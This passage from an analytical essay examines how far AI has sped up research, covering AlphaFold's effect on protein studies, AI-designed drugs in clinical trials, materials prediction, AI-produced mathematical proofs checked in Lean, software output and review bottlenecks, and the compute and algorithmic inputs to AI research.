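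Hill and Stein acknowledge that some experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for. But experiments also provide information that predictions lack. They cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which AlphaFold misplaced roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that it had positioned with very high confidence. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached.

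Researchers used AlphaFold mostly as an aid to experiments. Crystallographers can interpret X-ray data more easily if they start from the structure of a similar protein. Among new structures that resembled nothing in the archive, the share solved this way rose from just under 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. By the end of the period, researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures they solved this way without a close relative in the archive.

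This help did not noticeably raise the total number of structures. A likely reason is that interpreting the data is only the last of several difficult steps. A laboratory still has to produce the protein, purify it and, for crystallography, crystallize it.

### Effects on other research about proteins

AlphaFold made more difference to biologists who needed protein structures but did not produce them than to those who did. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with those that had none, for which the predictions were new information. Basic research on the proteins without a structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others.

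Andrea Pauli's laboratory was studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein led them to suspect that three sperm proteins form a complex that recognises the egg protein, and further experiments supported the idea.

The percentage overstates how much research on proteins grew overall. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in the study had an experimental structure, but each attracted on average 9 to 18 times as many papers as a protein without one. If research on the other 92 per cent rose by 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 8 to 11 per cent. The comparison is also relative, so some of the difference could come from researchers moving from well-studied proteins to others.

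Hill and Stein found no corresponding rise in early drug research, as measured by published tests of potential drugs on the proteins whose structures were new. The estimates are imprecise and cover only three years, and companies keep many such tests secret. Still, the result fits the idea that biologists must learn what a protein does before anyone can use its shape to develop a drug.

### Deeper or broader knowledge

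Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a different conclusion from much of the same data. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For proteins it predicted fully, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of known ones.

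Researchers also deposited more structures that show a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold2 was not built to predict, and fewer from unexplored protein families. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on later AI systems, which will learn from these experiments. A laboratory that solves an unusual protein bears the whole cost, while everyone who trains a model on the result benefits.

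The total could have stayed flat despite a 41 per cent rise for well-predicted proteins if researchers had switched to them from poorly predicted ones. That switch should have raised the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for newly solved proteins, but Hill and Stein found that this average fell slightly, by about one point. They also cite a study by Qian in which researchers moved away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. So there is good evidence that AlphaFold changed how researchers work, but the studies' findings conflict on which proteins it led them to choose.

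*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracked new and active ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025 and also found that AlphaFold had a limited effect on the field itself. AlphaFold seems to have introduced new concepts mainly among computational specialists, while elsewhere it revived questions that researchers had nearly stopped studying. Cryo-electron microscopy, by contrast, changed experimental work throughout the field.

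### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* It has four main stages, which Hill and Stein illustrate with saquinavir, a drug against HIV:

1. Researchers find a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Experiments in the 1980s showed that HIV could not produce infectious copies without an enzyme called protease.
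2. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and then improve it. Once the shape of the protease was known in 1989, they could design molecules to fit into it.
3. Researchers test the most promising molecule for safety, largely in animals.
4. Doctors test it in people, after which regulators decide whether to approve it.

Regulators approved the HIV drug saquinavir in 1995, six years after the structure of its target, HIV protease, was published, because they had sped up their reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic. Approval usually takes 10 to 15 years.

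AI has so far shortened mainly the first two stages. The clearest example is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that it took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies, compared with three to four years by older methods. This saves one and a half to two and a half years, or 10 to 25 per cent of a development time of 10 to 15 years.

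Trials in people then take place in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: first signs of benefit | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
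| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

If "several months" means half a year, the three trial phases take a total of two to six and a half years, not counting the gaps between them or the final review. Trials also cost more than discovery, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on trials.

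AI-assisted work produced the drug candidate rentosertib in 18 months. Its Phase 3 trial alone will take about twice as long. The trial began in September 2026, with a plan to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and should run until the end of 2029.

### Do AI-designed drugs work better?

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, which owns it, says about 70 per cent of patients in two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In another trial, more than 35 per cent had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate with Sotyktu, an existing pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA aims to decide on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

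Zasocitinib's phase 3 results are strong evidence that the drug works but weaker evidence that AI improves drug discovery. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call the drug AI-designed. It also acts on the same protein as an earlier drug, Sotyktu (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*). Computation helped find a better molecule for a known target, which avoided much of the risk of choosing the wrong target.

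The drug rentosertib is a harder test of AI because AI also chose its target. In a Phase 2 trial, patients on higher doses had better lung function, but only 71 people took part. Other candidates have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, which got no further than an early trial.

Success rates across many drugs are better evidence than single cases. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry average. The Phase 2 rate was 40 per cent, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS gives a more recent Phase 2 rate of 45 per cent for companies built around AI, compared with 29 per cent for the industry.

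The two Phase 2 comparisons differ mainly in the average success rate they use for ordinary drugs, which is near 40 per cent in one and near 30 per cent in the other. They put the success rate for AI companies' drugs at 40 and 45 per cent, a difference that would be one drug in a sample of 20. Whether AI companies do better than average therefore depends on which average is right. Both sources warn that the samples are small, and Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, says that AI has not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

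A higher success rate would be valuable even if trials took as long as they do now. By the FDA's figures, about 6 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases, while KSL puts the share of candidates that win approval at about 12 per cent. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 85 per cent and the other rates stayed the same, 21 per cent more drugs would pass all three phases. Raising only the Phase 2 rate, from 29 to 45 per cent, would increase the number by 55 per cent.

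Some companies now use AI to predict which trials will fail, which applies the search model to the most expensive tests. At a success rate of 12 per cent, a company has to take about eight candidates into trials for each approval. If choosing candidates better doubled the rate, it would need about four.

One such company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so the record is promising but far too short to rely on. The chemist Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, told a conference in Shanghai that there are good computer models for atoms and proteins but that "we don't have good computer models for patients".

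### Predicted materials and real ones

In materials science, AI can produce candidates far faster than laboratories can make them. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystals and identified 380,000 as stable. A laboratory that made one a day would need over a thousand years to make them all. When DeepMind announced the results in 2023, it said that other laboratories had independently made 736, or about 0.2 per cent, of the stable crystals.

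That number shows that GNoME can recognise crystals that really form, but not that laboratories made them because of GNoME or that anyone has found a use for them. A stable crystal may be too expensive to produce, or may do nothing that existing materials don't already do.

Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech searched for materials that could remove carbon dioxide from the air. They trained a model on 40 million simulations to pick out promising metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals full of cavities that can hold gas. Critics objected that the candidates would not bind carbon dioxide as predicted. One of the researchers, A. J. Medford, replied that the team had set out to try better techniques, not to "conclusively identify new materials". That is a reasonable aim, but it means that the number of candidates is a poor guide to the number of useful materials.

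### A paper that MIT disowned

A working paper from late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, seemed to show that AI could overcome these obstacles. The paper, by a doctoral student at MIT, described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the new materials led to more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported its results.

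In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The paper's figures therefore provide no evidence of how AI affects work in a materials laboratory.

The paper was persuasive partly because it claimed to have what other studies lacked: random assignment, a large group of working scientists, and results that ran from the first idea to a product. But it did not name the company, so outsiders could not ask the company for its records. Research on AI still relies heavily on private company data. The organisations behind the studies of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude users are at least named, though outsiders can't check their records either.

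### Automated laboratories

One way to relieve a bottleneck in testing is to have robots run the tests. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, robots raise δ, the number of tests, while better predictions raise γ, the chance that each test succeeds. A tenfold gain in each would make the search a hundred times as productive.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a test of this combination. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and the model used the results to choose the next round. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost of producing a protein was 40 per cent below the previous lowest.

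Few research groups could run that many reactions by hand, so the robots clearly eased the limit on how many a group can run. But the companies demonstrated the saving on only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load materials. The task also suited automation unusually well because each reaction was small and its result was easy to measure.

Other experiments are much harder to automate. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that robots can do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much more difficult. He also said that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that specialists still have to distinguish real effects from errors caused by the robots' instruments.

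Failed projects can still limit output after experiments are industrialised. Between 2000 and 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative built high-throughput pipelines for solving protein structures. Mohnen and Gans report that each structure cost about $66,000 to $138,000, compared with $100,000 to $300,000 for ordinary projects. Yet fewer than 3 per cent of the selected proteins yielded an archived structure, because projects failed at every step.

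If a pipeline has six steps that each succeed 55 per cent of the time, only about 2.8 per cent of proteins yield a structure (0.55^6 ≈ 0.028). Doubling the pipeline's speed doubles the number of structures, but also the money spent on failures. Predicting which proteins will fail would save that money.

In drug development, the limit on speed shifts from laboratory work to clinical trials. Robots and better predictions could bring more candidates to trials, but the trial of rentosertib would still have to follow each patient for 52 weeks.

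## Mathematics and software, where thinking is most of the work

If slow experiments limit what AI can do for biology and medicine, fields that don't depend on them should gain the most. Mathematicians don't have to follow patients for 52 weeks, and programmers can test most code within minutes. Anthropic's scenarios also implied that statistics and computer science would gain the most. Results from 2026 can be used to check this prediction for mathematics and software.

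### Set problems and open problems

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* recounts that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Olympiad problems are set problems, whose answers somebody already knows, while research deals with open problems, where nobody knows whether a claim is true. Besides finding proofs, mathematicians have to choose questions worth answering and explain their proofs well enough for others to reuse the methods.

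A project called First Proof tested AI on ten problems contributed by mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but had not published the solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that four AI systems tried the problems in the second round, and that seven of the ten received at least one passing grade from expert referees.

It can be hard to tell whether a mathematical problem is still unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which saved some searching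 but added no new mathematics.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition of an even number as twice a whole number. The two numbers are therefore 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms or theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

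Without such a check, experts have to read every attempt. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 submissions. With Lean, an AI system can make hundreds of failed attempts without taking up anyone's time.

Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem, in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). AI systems can now do much of the translation into Lean.

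The kernel cannot check whether the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. In an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine of them, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. One of the others asked about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several definitions. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

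### The cost of solving an Erdős problem

The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that AI companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed a benchmark with Bloom to provide these figures. Bloom picked 68 problems he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to give a proof or disproof in Lean.

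OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems for a total of over $220,000, or $44,000 each. The three additional solutions cost about $200,000, or about $67,000 each.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
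|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts together cost at most $5,400, so more than 97 per cent of the money went on failures. As in the search for drugs and materials, the cost of a success depends mostly on how often attempts succeed. But repeating an attempt seems to help only with problems the system is already able to solve. Every attempt Astra made at two of the problems succeeded, while all 172 attempts at the 63 unsolved problems failed. Knowing in advance which problems an AI system can solve would reduce the cost of each success to a few hundred dollars.

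Even $44,000 is not much for a result of this kind. If a mathematician costs a university $150,000 a year, that covers three and a half months of work, and specialists have worked on many of these problems for decades. The benchmark may also understate what Astra can do, since a correct argument gets no credit if the budget runs out while the model is translating it into Lean.

The score of two was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

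### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or about eleven for each group of results. This ratio only approximates a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and a group may answer more than one question. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

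Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI has published neither the prompts nor the model. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, regards this claim as unverified until others can replicate it. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

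About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Problems with others emerged within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher because experts have had time to study only some of the manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

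The papers' writing varies in quality as much as their mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees at First Proof's ratio of referees to submissions. With Lean, the referees could skip the search for errors in fewer than half of the results, and they would still have to judge whether any of the results matter. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed.

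Even specialists need time to judge how original a proof is. Scientific American reported that one of ten results OpenAI announced in August looked less novel after mathematicians found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Combining old ideas is a normal part of research, though, and a coauthor of the 2019 paper called the step creative.

The model may also have chosen some of its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has started to choose research questions, which scientists in the usage studies mostly did themselves.

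### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the company, its model found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

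Mathematicians believe that the proof is correct, but they have struggled to learn from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, told NPR that the paper could become useful after serious rewriting (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, so a reader who masters the paper still won't understand the proof that the computer checked. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

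The 88-hour figure may also make the model look more productive than it was. Two mathematicians who were close to a solution, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending about $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies this (Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*). If they are right, people did part of the work, and the computing cost far more than 88 hours suggests.

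On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the line of attack, and Claude made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

The Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof the next day. They checked that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims a generalised version. James Maynard, an Oxford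 mathematician, said no human yet fully understood the proof (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spares him some technical difficulties, although nobody has checked it and he doubts anyone understands it (72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*).

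The methods in a proof are often more valuable than the theorem, but people can reuse them only once they understand them. For example, an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. In the idea production function, a proof with reusable methods raises φ, which measures how much past progress helps new research, whereas an unreadable proof adds only a single result to the stock of knowledge.

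AI systems might reuse methods that no person has understood. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that certain algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. OpenAI published nine more papers the next day. Many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The companies have not shown that the models built on their own earlier proofs, but if the models did, progress could continue for some time without people reading the proofs.

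For now, mathematics has gained more from AI in a year than any laboratory science, at least in the number of open problems solved. AI still lacks the ability to solve the 51 problems on Bloom's list that remained open in late October. For the problems AI has solved, the scarce resource is the time of the few people who can judge and explain the answers. In October OpenAI said its model had settled part of another Millennium problem, on the foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

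### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers also work without laboratories, and their employers record almost everything they do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

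*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because factors other than AI may have caused part of that rise, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

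That estimate depends on the method. Two alternatives, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general trends. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the data cannot show which estimate is right.

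The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44 per cent in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with METR's trial, in which AI slowed down programmers working on large, long-established projects.

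The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company let AI do much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

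The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold over the same period, to about $19.

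### More code than finished software

Pull request counts don't measure how much software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work beyond pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same week would have been less reliable, because many who seemed not to use AI may have used it privately.

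The table gives the estimated output of developers who used every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, relative to their output without AI:

| Measure | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180 per cent rise in coding activity is a rise in commits; releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work still needed to combine, review and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace another) between AI output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25. In Benjamin Jones's model, this corresponds to a θ of −3 (1 − 1/0.25), a much tighter bottleneck than the −1 he prefers, and it lowers his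 limit for perfect machines from 2.25 to 1.72.

Bottlenecks may not explain all of the decline from 17.3 to 1.3. AI tends to produce long code, so a line of AI code may do less than a line written by a person. Releases may also have become larger, which a count of releases doesn't measure. If developers complete 2.5 times as many pull requests and publish 1.3 times as many releases, the average release contains almost twice as many changes.

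Larger releases should still be worth more to users, but the data on users are discouraging. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

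The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much developers gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, yet raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The same caution applies to companies' reports of how much of their own code AI writes.

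Software thus fits the prediction only at the stage of writing code. Releases rose 1.3-fold, less than the roughly twofold gain that Anthropic's scenario gives for computer science, even though programmers have no experiments to wait for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review limited output. Handing much of the review to AI eased this constraint, but changes written by AI still took longer to get through review than others. For consumer apps, the limit now seems to be users' attention.

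Researchers write much of their code to analyse a single dataset, and that code needs no customers. The productivity gain there could be closer to the gain in coding itself. But often nobody reviews such code, and a mistake in it can end up in the published result.

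## What AI research is made of, and whether computing power limits it

AI developers work at keyboards, like the programmers in the previous section, but they also have to wait for experiments. To find out whether a change improves a model, they usually have to train a model with that change and test it, which takes computing power ("compute"). If compute is scarce enough, faster coding won't give an AI company more results, just as it didn't for the laboratory with the full cluster.

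### From an idea to a finished model

Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding each word's position in a text, are now a standard part of language models. A researcher with an idea for an improvement like this writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in that change, and compares how much compute each needs to predict text equally well. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, because the benefit may disappear. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

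The gains from different improvements can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of well-known improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 21.7 compared with the old design, but combining the improvements reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Developers therefore have to test combinations as well as single changes, which takes more trial runs.

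Other staff prepare the data. They filter text from the internet, have existing models write new text (synthetic data), and build practice environments in which software scores a model's attempts at a task. The company then does the final training of the model it will release. During pre-training the model learns to predict text, and during post-training it learns to follow instructions and work through problems. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

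### The inputs and their growth

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures on what AI companies put into research. Most are outsiders' estimates because the companies publish little.

| Input | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about a third of the cost of developing a model | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023–2025 |
| Experimental compute | about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | unknown; the world's AI chips grow about 3.3 times a year |
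| Final training runs | about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 |
| Inference compute for research | unknown | very fast at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Data | unknown | unknown |

The split between experiments and final training comes from Epoch AI, whose 90 per cent figure covers all training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. So most of the compute goes on finding out what to do in the final run. These are shares of compute alone and exclude other spending, such as salaries and data.

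Inference compute runs the AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1 per cent or less. Agents and experiments use the same chips, so a company that runs more agents has fewer chips left to test the agents' ideas, unless it buys more.

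Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead be trained on problems whose answers software can check. In biology, this training is slower and more expensive because checking an answer may require a laboratory.

### How to measure better algorithms

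If one model reaches a certain test score with 10^25 training operations and a later model reaches it with 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold.

Nobody can observe this efficiency directly across the industry, so researchers infer it as a residual, the part of progress that growth in compute does not explain. In the simplest version, capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, which gives

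A = C / T

If capability, measured in suitable units, rises 12-fold in a year and training compute rises fourfold, efficiency has tripled. This estimate has the same weakness as total factor productivity, which economists calculate in the same way. It includes any errors in measuring capability or compute, as well as the effect of anything else that improves models, such as better data.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used this approach on pre-training and found a gain of about 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model to scores from many tests. As a check, it also compared individual models to see whether the compute needed for a given capability fell and whether capability rose at a given amount of compute. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, gave an overall guess of 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood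 driver of AI progress* (February 2026). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
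| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60 times | |

The later studies measure something broader, so the higher figures do not show that progress has sped up since 2024. They include some gains from post-training, and Ho's guess is meant to include all of them. Companies also rarely disclose training compute any more, so many of the inputs are guesses.

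Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can inflate estimates of gains in training efficiency. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of the larger model BERT and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT had to learn from. A company at the frontier has no larger model for its new model to learn from.

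Ho himself finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would mean a millionfold improvement between two models of fairly similar design. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found a slower rate using a narrower measure. They estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

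### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed known improvements from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published figures for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

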